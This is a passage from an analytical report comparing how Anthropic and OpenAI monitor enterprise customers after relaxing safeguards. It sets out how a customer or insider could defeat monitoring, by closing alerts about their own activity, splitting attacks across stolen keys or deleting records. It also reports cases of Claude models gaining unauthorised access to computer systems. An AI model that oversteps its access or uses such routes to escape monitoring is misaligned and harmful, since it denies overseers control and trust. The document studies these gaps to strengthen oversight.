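| Storage | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | the customer's cloud account | infrastructure the customer controls |
| Software that reads the records | the provider's | Anthropic's, or the cloud provider's on some platforms | OpenAI's |
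| People at the provider who can read them | a few approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | none | none, unless the customer shares them |
| Who receives the alert | the provider | the customer | the customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who decides what to do | the provider | the customer | the customer and OpenAI |

### When the customer is the problem

EFS works best against a thief with a stolen API key, because the customer wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does and the customer's security team can cancel the key. The team still has to act quickly. In the earlier example of a thief who sends 2,000 hostile requests, suppose they arrive at 200 an hour and the software raises an alert after 100. If the team takes four hours to cancel the key, another 800 get through. A small software company may not have someone watching at 3 a.m., as a large bank might, but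 it could connect the alert to a tool that disables the key automatically. OpenAI could suspend the account after a severe signal without waiting for the customer.

An ordinary employee who misuses the model is also likely to get caught if a separate security team reads the alerts. The design is much weaker if the misuser runs the alert queue, because under EFS that person receives the Safety Case about their own activity and can close it. The customer could prevent this by sending a copy of each Safety Case to its internal auditors, much as payment-card rules stop assessors from judging controls they designed. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the current service mentions such a requirement.

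If the company is malicious, sending it the alerts may be worse than sending them to nobody. A front company that bought access to prepare cyberattacks would learn which activities the software had detected and could change its methods. OpenAI's customers get the same information, but OpenAI also gets a signal and can close the account. In the EFS design, Anthropic would have to rely on the checks it made before granting access and on whatever its single-request classifiers caught.

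Even a deployer with no bad intent can mishandle an alert. Suppose its agent breaks into another company's server. The deployer's lawyers may prefer that it fix the agent quietly, while the other company would want to know at once. The deployer again bears only part of the damage, so it has less reason to act than the people at risk.

An attacker could also use keys stolen from three companies and carry out one step through each, so that each company would see only its own part of the attack. A provider that received a category and severity from all three might notice similar alerts arriving together. But if no step looked suspicious enough to raise an alert, the provider would need software that compared records from different customers. Neither company's announcement describes doing that with customer-held data.

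Finally, the customer controls the storage and the keys, so it might delete the records or block access before the software reads them. The provider could guard against this by refusing requests whenever its software can't read the recent records.

### What OpenAI can do after a signal

OpenAI can't tell from the signal "cyber, severe" whether it describes an intrusion or an authorised test. If the customer says it was a test, OpenAI can't check the conversation unless the customer shares it, so an honest customer may have to reveal confidential text to get a mistaken suspension lifted. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved difficulties of such systems.

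OpenAI has other retention arrangements to fall back on. Its developer documentation lists these:

| Option | Content that OpenAI stores for abuse monitoring | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | prompts and responses, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | none | nobody |
| Zero Data Retention | none | nobody |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | none, because the customer stores it | OpenAI's automated systems |
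| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | encrypted records, such as flagged content and a sample of requests | automated systems, and people only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | automated systems and human reviewers |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention keep the same content out of the monitoring logs. Zero Data Retention also stops some API features from saving conversations for later use. Customers need approval for either, and OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Customers who use Private Safety Processing and hold the records themselves must also set up the storage and meet further technical and operational requirements in a separate OpenAI guide.

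Safety Retention matters most for a customer under suspicion. It lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, for particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag, so a severe signal could still lead to human review. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. This notice is fair to an honest bank, which may need time to move its confidential work elsewhere, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to stop. Safety Retention also wouldn't give OpenAI the earlier conversations, which would still be in the customer's storage.

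One exception applies to everybody. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier detects a possible case, it keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention. OpenAI says the law requires it and other providers to report apparent cases.

This exception shows that a provider can offer zero data retention and still keep a narrow category of content for human review. It could in principle do the same for suspected biological weapons work. Such work would be harder to review, because a reviewer can usually recognise an abusive image on its own but may have to read weeks of a company's correspondence to recognise a split attack. Pharmaceutical firms would also face many more false alarms about biology than about images. But a provider could limit the exception to the most severe alerts, and customers would know about it before they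 signed.

### The gap before EFS was ready

Anthropic announced EFS in September, before customers could use it, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. Under the payment-card rules, a substitute has to be running when the original control stops, but here the original stopped first. EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November, so some customers could have gone about 12 weeks with neither 30-day retention nor its replacement.

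The gap was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's announcement named only the Fable models, which have the extra safeguards, and Anthropic decided who was eligible. Classifiers still checked each request. But Anthropic announced no temporary control against attacks spread over many requests, which were the reason for retention. It also said that some recent misuse had involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, so a customer's good character would not rule out misuse. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

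Anthropic may have been right to accept this risk for a few months to keep its customers, but it didn't compensate for the risk. Publishing its estimate of the added risk, or at least an end date for the grant, would have been useful, since Anthropic had called retention essential only weeks earlier.

### What customers can get now

The public beta is available through Anthropic's own platform, including the version on Amazon Web Services, and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. It is not yet available on Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and the data stays within its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage. Anthropic must confirm that an organisation is eligible, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

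Thirty-day retention remains the default for the covered models, which now include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the older form of zero data retention on these models only with express authorisation. A company can also turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace and do its confidential work in other workspaces, using models that don't require retention.

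EFS customers can't submit new batch jobs or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. Other features still work but fall outside the arrangement. If a developer uploads a document through Anthropic's Files API, for example, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires. The API may not block the upload, so a bank could believe it had zero data retention and still leave client files with Anthropic.

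Anthropic also says that it may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even with zero data retention. If this exception applies to EFS, Anthropic would have some evidence against a malicious customer, but the exception would be hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copies. A customer should therefore ask whether the exception applies to EFS before signing.

### Custody and sight

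Customers have good reasons to want custody of their records. A law firm can't waive its clients' confidentiality just because a software vendor has a sensible safety policy. A database of conversations from every large US bank would be a tempting target for thieves and spies. The customer's staff can often judge an alert better than the provider's, because they know what the user was supposed to be doing. In a testimonial for EFS quoted by Help Net Security, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

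Providers need to see enough to act when a customer won't. They also learn from attacks, but Anthropic doesn't use the EFS records to train its classifiers, so an attack on one bank won't directly improve the filter that protects the next. This is a drawback of leaving the records with customers, though customers could reduce it by choosing to share the details of confirmed attacks.

These interests conflict less than they seemed to in the dispute over retention. Confidentiality rules mostly concern the content of the records, and a provider can learn that a severe alert has occurred without reading them. A biology alert from a small law firm might still hint at a client's business, and a false alert might interrupt the firm's service. But these harms are small compared with the risk that only the attacker knows about an attack. On this point OpenAI's design is better, and Anthropic could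 add a similar notification of severe alerts without taking back custody of anyone's data.

The signal matters even more if the provider has also relaxed the customer's filters or refusals, because monitoring may then be the only remaining safeguard that could catch an insider. Anthropic already requires retention by default for its cyber programme. A provider that accepts customer-held records in such a case should also check that alerts lead to action. It could arrange with the customer's auditors to send a harmless series of requests that should raise a severe alert, without telling the security team, and time the team's response.

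## Who is responsible when relaxed access reaches the deployer's own customers?

A bank that gets an alert about an employee's use of a model can question that person the same day, but a company that sells a security product built on the same model may know its customers only by an email address and a payment card. If these unvetted customers can reach a model with relaxed safeguards, the provider learns little about who is using it from its checks on the company.

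In the earlier invented example, vetted staff made one harmful attempt per million requests, the public made 100, and every attempt succeeded with the filter off. Suppose a company's vetted staff send 90% of its requests, and customers who behave like the public send the other 10%. Successful attempts then rise from 1 to 10.9 per million requests, and the customers account for about 92% of them.

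An attacker the provider has turned away could also become a customer of the approved company. The attacker's requests would then arrive under the company's API key, mixed with other customers' requests.

### Anthropic's four kinds of use

Approval for Anthropic's cyber programme covers only internal use by default, which means work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers bug-hunting that the organisation does independently and not for a client. For anything that reaches customers, Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product:

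| Kind of use | Who directs the model | What customers receive | Can a company apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | approved staff | nothing | yes, for any tier |
| Managed service | the company's staff | finished work that the staff have reviewed | yes |
| Constrained product | the company's software | results from a defensive tool, but no raw output | yes, for Defense Access with data retention on |
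| Unconstrained product | customers, for example by writing prompts | possibly the model's raw output | not yet |

The rule matters most to penetration-testing firms, whose business is client work. A firm with Red Team Access can't use it on a client's network until Anthropic also approves the firm's managed service. It has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A company that serves customers without this approval can lose its place in the programme.

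In a managed service, a trained person sees each result before the customer does. That person can still be deceived, for instance by a client who doesn't own the network it wants tested. Customers of a constrained product can't write prompts, but they may choose what the product examines, so someone could still upload stolen code to a scanner and receive a list of the code's flaws. The company would have to check separately that the customer has a right to the code.

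In another arrangement, Anthropic itself vets customers of some third-party platforms that run on Claude. These customers can ask the platform for an enrolment link and apply to Anthropic directly. This process would be slow for an app with thousands of casual users, but it suits a tool that a few hundred security teams buy.

### OpenAI's partners and intermediaries

OpenAI doesn't let customers extend Daybreak to anyone outside their organisation. Customers may not resell it, embed it in a product or pass outsiders' requests through to it. If a company's account also serves its own customers, the company can turn on Daybreak only for internal projects.

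Companies that want to serve others can apply to the partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. OpenAI describes two routes much like Anthropic's. A partner can build the model into a product with bounded workflows and curated outputs, or have its trained staff operate the model and give the customer the results. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the underlying model stays with the partner. The safeguards "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work, so a partner's customer can't tell from the announcement which of these apply.

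A broader rule took effect on 20 November 2026. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), any service that lets third parties access OpenAI's models directly needs prior approval, even if the models have their default safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives the example of model routers, which pass requests on to different models. An app doesn't need approval just because a model powers its features. Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, examine suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently.

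OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. The new rule brings back prior review for a much smaller group.

OpenAI distinguishes direct access from app features, while Anthropic distinguishes constrained from unconstrained products. A homework app with a chat box might count as an app feature under OpenAI's rule, even though pupils can type whatever they like. That is tolerable while the default safeguards are on, because they also apply to the pupils' prompts. If the provider had relaxed them for the app, every pupil could use the relaxed model through the chat box.

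### What an indemnity does

Providers also use contracts to move responsibility to the deployer. OpenAI's *Service terms* make anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for its configuration and the resulting output. But the clause opens with "As between you and OpenAI", so it only divides responsibility between those two parties. A third party harmed by the output never agreed to the clause and may still be able to sue OpenAI.

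The addendum for OpenAI's biology programme includes an *indemnity* for such a lawsuit, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If someone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, the customer must pay the damages and reasonable legal fees. Only government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt.

Suppose a laboratory's employee misuses the model to make a toxin, and a victim wins $10 million from OpenAI. The laboratory owes OpenAI the full amount, but if it has only $1 million, OpenAI bears the other $9 million, and the victim's injury is the same however the two companies split the bill.

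An indemnity can prevent harm only indirectly, by giving the deployer a reason to be careful. It raises *a*, the deployer's share of the damage in the earlier inequality, 250*b* > 30*ah*. But if victims can trace only one harmful answer in five, *a* is at most 0.2, even if the deployer pays in full for every harm they trace. The deployer would then still want a relaxation that did more harm than good when *h*, the average damage from a harmful request, was between about 8 and 42 times *b*, the value of a legitimate answer. That range is narrower than the 8 to 83 when *a* was 0.1, but it is still wide.

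The indemnity is least useful against the worst harms in biology, which could cost far more than any laboratory owns. It also doesn't cover harm from a use that complied with the terms. And it may make the provider less careful, because a bad approval costs the provider less.

Another clause in the addendum does more to prevent harm. It lets OpenAI suspend or end access without a refund, or demand further assurances, whenever OpenAI thinks this is necessary for safety. That can stop the next harmful request if OpenAI learns of the problem in time.

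### The bus company that declined an alarm

Product law can settle what a manufacturer owes to a stranger, which a contract can't. In New York, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective design, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The closest precedent for relaxing safety settings is an exception to this rule that the New York Court of Appeals set out in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999).

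A co-worker reversing a school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in their employer's parking yard. The bus manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed. The employer's president turned it down because "it screams" and the yard's neighbours were already complaining about noise. He told drivers to be cautious and sound the ordinary horn instead.

The court sided with the manufacturer. It held that a product without an optional safety device is not defective if three conditions are met:

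1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without the device, in the circumstances in which it plans to use the product.

A buyer who meets these conditions is better placed than the manufacturer to decide.

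New York courts apply the requirement of actual knowledge literally. In a 2021 appeal, a truck's buyer had testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was an option. That testimony was enough to put his knowledge in dispute. A deployer that loosens a safeguard by accident, for example by giving an agent a weaker guardrail than the one on its model, would be in a similar position.

The second condition was decisive in a case about a dock leveler, a ramp that bridges the gap between a warehouse and a truck. The warehouse had declined a device that locks trucks to the dock and relied on wedges under the wheels instead. A truck pulled away before anyone had placed the wedges, and a worker fell. In *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc*, Pigott (2009) wrote for a majority that let the worker's design claim proceed. The manufacturer had warned in its own brochure that wedges were ineffective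 and that trucks could creep forward even with them in place.

AI providers publish similar warnings. If a provider calls a safeguard essential in a risk report and then removes it for a deployer, a claimant could quote the report. The dissenting judge in the dock case would have set an easier test, requiring only that some buyers could safely do without the device. Almost any relaxation would pass, since there is usually some deployer that could use it safely.

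### The rented loader

A deployer with customers of its own looks more like the rental company in a later case than like the bus company. Elias Fasolas rented a small Bobcat loader for two days to clear his family's land. A tree came through the open front of the cab and crushed him. The rental company had bought the loader for about $22,000 without an optional $800 to $1,000 kit that included a protective door. A jury assigned half the fault to the rental company and a quarter each to the manufacturer and its distributor.

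In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), Chief Judge DiFiore rejected the lower courts' holding that the *Scarangella* exception could never apply to a sale to a rental company. An appeal court had reasoned that such a company has no control over its renters, but she wrote that control over how people use the product is relevant, not decisive, because a rental company can reduce the risk by choosing whom it rents to and for what purpose. The company can also be held liable itself, so it has a financial reason to reduce the risk. Her court ordered a new trial for the manufacturer and distributor without deciding whether they met the three conditions.

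Judge Rivera dissented. The rental company neither used the loader nor controlled the place where it was used, so she thought it couldn't weigh the risk for the renter. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a weekend gardener to weigh the risk after a five-minute explanation.

Applied to a deployer, the three conditions look like this:

| Condition | The deployer's staff use the model | The deployer's customers use the model |
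|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | it knows what it asked to relax, but perhaps not what the safeguard was catching | the same |
| Reasonable safety without the safeguard | plausible for supervised work on its own systems | plausible if staff review each result, but much harder to show for an open chat box |
| Ability to weigh the risk | good, because it assigns and supervises the work | depends on how it screens customers and limits what they can do |

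The four disputes are only an analogy, since all were about physical machines under one state's law and none of the judgments decides who is liable for an AI model. The bus alarm was an optional extra, whereas a default safeguard is standard equipment that the provider removes on request. The danger in the bus yard was an accident, mostly to the buyer's own employees, but a relaxed model can help an attacker harm people who have no connection with the deployer. A bus manufacturer loses control of the bus when it sells it, but an AI provider can restore a filter at any time, which gives it more responsibility for what happens after it approves a request.

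The legal test is also a poor guide to whether a substitute works. DiFiore noted that there was no evidence the driver in *Scarangella* had sounded the horn, and Scarangella testified that she hadn't heard one. The substitute apparently failed, yet the court still excused the manufacturer. A provider that met this test might escape liability without protecting anyone, so it should still ask for the evidence that payment-card assessors require.

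### How the EU divides the duties

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, but its terms can be confusing. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the Act's definition of a deployer as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. If a software company builds a hiring tool on Claude and sells it under its own name, the company is the tool's *provider* under the Act. Anthropic is the provider of the general-purpose model inside the tool, and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

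CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that obligations can apply to both the model and the system. The model's provider must give documentation to the companies that build on it. For the most capable models, the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The hiring tool's provider has its own duties, including risk management and human oversight, because the Act classes such tools as high-risk.

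The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July. It moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties on model providers already apply, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that the Commission could enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. In late 2026, the model's provider therefore has enforceable duties, while many of the hiring tool provider's duties have yet to take effect.

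Relaxing safety settings doesn't appear to move the model provider's duties to the deployer. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only in some cases. The suggested threshold is a modification that takes one-third of the computing power used to train the original. A deployer that gets a looser filter does no training, so the model's provider would still have to deal with systemic risks from traffic it had agreed not to filter.

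The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A deployer that wants a looser sexual-content filter for adult fiction still has to prevent both, and an indemnity can't make a banned system legal. The Commission may provide more detail, since *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on applying the Act's rules about responsibilities along the value chain.

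### Who knows enough to decide?

The best argument for leaving the decision to deployers is that they know their circumstances. The bus company's president knew where his buses reversed and what the neighbours would put up with. OpenAI similarly says that its security partners know their customers' systems and how their teams work. Uniform protection can also exclude some users. The Bobcat loader could take 150 attachments, and DiFiore worried that requiring every safety device on every rented machine would make the loader too expensive for occasional users. A provider that refused all relaxations for customer-facing products would similarly shut out small companies that can't hire their own security analysts but could buy a well-designed tool.

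Rivera drew the opposite conclusion from the same 150 attachments. She argued that the more uses a product has, the better placed its manufacturer is to analyse the risks. This applies even more strongly to AI models, because the provider sees attacks on all its customers. Deployers can also find it hard to turn what they know into working controls. When OpenAI published model safety policies for apps that teenagers use, it said that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules.

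A tutoring company knows that its users are 13 and knows which lessons the provider's filter interrupts, but it has no way of knowing which jailbreaks are spreading this month. The provider should therefore give a lot of weight to what the deployer says about who its users are and what they need, and much less to what it says about whether its own filter will stop an attacker.

Responsibility should follow what each company can control. The deployer chooses its customers and decides what its product lets them do, so it should answer for both. The provider should answer for its decision to relax the safeguard, and for leaving it relaxed after signs of misuse. To act on those signs, the provider needs to tell end users apart. The deployer could attach a stable, anonymous label to each person's requests, which would let the provider block a single attacker without learning anyone's name or cutting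 off the whole product.

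## When have substitute controls proved hollow in other industries?

The bus company replaced a reversing alarm with an instruction to sound the horn, and there was no evidence that the driver had sounded it. Similar failures involving a self-driving test car, a nuclear plant and a radiation therapy machine are much better documented. In each case, a company went without a safeguard and relied on a substitute that looked adequate on paper.

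### The operator who replaced the brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

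Volvo had built the car with a system that warned of a collision and then braked automatically, including for pedestrians. Volvo's system was switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module couldn't prioritise between commands if both systems sent one. Volvo had enabled Uber to switch its system off, so its position was a little like that of a provider that relaxes a safeguard for a deployer.

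Uber relied on its own emergency braking and a human operator in the driver's seat. If its software detected that only hard braking could prevent a crash, it waited one second before acting, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It didn't warn the operator when this wait began. Uber expected the operator to see the danger and brake. After the wait, the software braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if this would still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

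The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, waited a second, and sounded the alarm with 0.2 seconds left. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

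The operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed that she was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The substitute could have worked, because the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-track exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. These exercises tested whether operators could react to a pedestrian, but not whether they would still be watching after dozens of uneventful laps. The operator in this crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

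Research on automation gives a reason to expect such lapses. People are poor at monitoring automated systems, and they are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A human backup can therefore become less effective as the software becomes more reliable, even if the person's instructions stay the same.

### Who was checking the operator?

Uber had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those violations should have prompted a wider check, since the control depended entirely on operators watching the road. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance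 award in late 2017.

The control had also changed since she started. Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the recording easier, and needing only one person per car let Uber run more cars. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. Anyone who had approved the two-person arrangement in summer 2017 would have been relying on a weaker one by the following spring.

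Uber didn't need outside approval to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking in its self-driving test cars. Arizona required no application to test a self-driving car with a person inside. Companies testing empty cars had to send the state a written statement of compliance, but the state had no process for checking its accuracy. Switching off automatic emergency braking broke no federal standard either, because cars weren't required to have it.

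Volvo's braking would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

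The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

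Uber also left Volvo's braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which system should take priority. The incompatibility was a real constraint, of the kind a payment-card assessor might accept, but the companies resolved it within nine months once they had a strong enough reason. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a constraint exists and what it would take to remove it.

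### The fire patrols at Waterford 3

Nuclear plants routinely use substitute controls. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged numerous safety systems, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote detailed rules requiring plants to protect the equipment that shuts down a reactor, for example with fire barriers, detectors and sprinklers. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that when one of these protections needs repair, a plant can use an "interim compensatory measure" without prior approval. This is often a fire watch, in which workers stay in or patrol an area to look for signs of fire.

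According to the NRC's *Waterford Steam Electric Station* (2016), seven contract workers at Entergy's Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana repeatedly skipped hourly fire patrols between July 2013 and April 2014 and initialled the logs as if they had done them. An Entergy supervisor received information about the suspected wrongdoing but wilfully failed to act on it. A contractor's manager also gave incomplete information about one worker's trustworthiness to the official deciding whether to restore that worker's access to the plant.

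Something similar had happened at the same plant 18 years earlier. NRC's *Inspection Report 50-382/95-20* (1996) says an anonymous caller told Entergy in July 1995 that patrol staff were putting tape on fire doors and then checking the tape instead of going inside. Entergy found tape or its residue on eight doors. Intact tape could show that nobody had opened a door, but not whether a fire had started inside.

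The following month, an auditor waited inside one of the areas for the 1 p.m. patrol. By 1:52 nobody had come, yet someone had signed the log for that patrol. A reviewer who saw only the log would not have known the entry was false.

Some patrols failed without any dishonesty. In May 1995, the plant recorded that a three-hour fire barrier was missing from a tank room, which meant somebody had to check the room every hour. The security department, which ran the patrols, didn't sign for the form until 11 August, so nobody patrolled the room for more than two months. The NRC inspectors called the process "fragmented and cumbersome". They found deficiencies in how the plant handled 9 of the 20 impairments they reviewed, although at least one of the errors had little effect on safety.

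Entergy blamed the deficiencies partly on the number of impairments. Some impairments had been open since 1991 or 1992, and the company set a goal of having fewer than ten at a time. Each patrol might have been easy to manage alone, but staff had to track a long list of rooms, each with its own instructions. A provider that grants thousands of exemptions could have the same difficulty keeping track of them.

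Entergy also gave its patrols handheld scanners in 1995. Workers had to scan a bar code in each area, and a computer listed any they had missed. The inspectors went on one patrol and thought it was good. But the scanners didn't prevent the falsified logs of 2013 and 2014, after which Entergy again introduced an electronic system alongside the paper log. This time it also had supervisors compare the logs with key-card or door-alarm records, and had someone observe the patrols at least twice a month.

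The NRC made Entergy's promised improvements legally binding rather than fining the company or issuing a notice of violation. The improvements included a review of similar incidents by an industrial psychologist or someone similarly qualified. In Herald-Guide's *Entergy not penalized for falsified inspections*, the company pointed out that it had found and reported the initial problem. Leniency may encourage other companies to report such problems, which is valuable when the regulator can't watch every patrol. But it may not have been enough to change Entergy's behaviour. A later order, described in World Nuclear News' *NRC issues confirmatory order for Entergy violations*, required the company to investigate why earlier corrective actions "had not been fully successful".

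The Farley plant had the same problem as Waterford. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* records that four contract employees there skipped fire patrols and falsified the logs between September and December 2011.

### Would an honest patrol have been enough?

Whether a patrol can replace a fire safeguard depends on what that safeguard does. If a smoke detector is broken, an hourly patrol can also detect fires, but more slowly. A fire that starts at a random moment will burn for half an hour on average before the next patrol, and for up to an hour.

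A patrol that replaces a missing fire barrier does a different job. The barrier is meant to keep a fire away from the backup cables for one to three hours, even if nobody knows about the fire. *NRC Fines Nuclear Power Plant for Fire Safety Violation*, from POGO, a watchdog group critical of the industry, objects that patrols can identify a fire only after it has started. They also can't enter areas where radiation is too high. A patrol may still put out a small fire or call for help before it spreads, but this depends on how fast the fire grows, which even perfect patrol records don't show.

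The NRC describes compensatory measures as short-term protection until a plant completes permanent repairs, but the GAO found that one reactor unit had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers. A temporary measure could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because the NRC's guidance called for repairs as quickly as possible but set no time limit, and the agency had no central database of long-running compensatory measures.

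The GAO recommended that the NRC define how long these measures could last. According to the GAO's follow-up, the NRC sampled existing measures during routine inspections and concluded that they ensured adequate protection. This is some reassurance about the patrols then in use, but it doesn't set a deadline for repairs.

### Software that checked its own work

The Therac-25, made by the Canadian company AECL, was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

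The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, it could hit the patient directly. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. AECL didn't duplicate all of these on the Therac-25, because the computer that controlled the machine could also check the positions.

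Relying on software made some sense, since software doesn't wear out as a switch does, but it can contain mistakes from the beginning. In 1986, an operator at a Texas hospital selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software registered only part of the change, leaving the beam at X-ray strength while the machine's other parts were set up for electrons. The software's own checks didn't prevent the treatment.

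The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software error as the Therac-25. The Therac-20's separate protective circuits shut off the beam, so the error blew fuses instead of causing overdoses. This is unusually good evidence about a substitute control, because the same fault occurred on a machine with the original safeguard and on one without it.

This was a common-cause failure. The same program set up the treatment and checked the setup, so an error in the program could cause both to fail. More checks in that program might have caught some errors, but they wouldn't have been independent.

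AECL's early safety work couldn't have revealed this. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis left out the software, although it was responsible for almost all of the machine's safety. When problems began, the investigation considered only the hardware. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch and modified its machines. Leveson and Turner report that a hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September 1985. In December, a patient there developed striped reddening of the skin after a treatment, and the hospital continued to treat her with the machine. Nobody recognised the overdose until after later accidents.

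In February 1987, after the sixth overdose, AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation reached an unsafe level. As Leveson and Turner explain, the circuit protected against a wide range of software errors and hardware faults. It measured the radiation itself, so its designers didn't have to predict which error would cause the next overdose.

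We have less evidence about how AECL built and checked its software than we have about Uber or Waterford, because nobody ever officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups and often controls those that remain. A company could therefore keep a hardware backup but lose the independence from software that made it useful.

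### What would count as a failure in payment cards?

Payment-card security has the most detailed rules for substitutes, but its breaches are harder to interpret. If thieves steal card numbers from a company that passed its PCI DSS assessment, the theft doesn't show that a compensating control failed. The company may have had no compensating controls because it met every requirement. If it did have one, the thieves may have used a route the control wasn't meant to block, or the company may have changed its systems after the assessment.

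A case would count as evidence only if it had a worksheet showing what the substitute was for, proof that an assessor had accepted it, and a forensic report tracing the theft through the gap it was supposed to cover. A breached company has little reason to publish its worksheet. Figures on how many companies use compensating controls wouldn't settle the question unless someone also compared their breach rates with those of similar companies that followed the original requirements.

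### Four failures that need different tests

Substitutes failed in four ways in these cases, and a check that catches one can easily miss another:

| What went wrong | Example | A check it could pass | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody performed the control | skipped patrols at Waterford | reading the signed logs | waiting in the room, or comparing the logs with door records |
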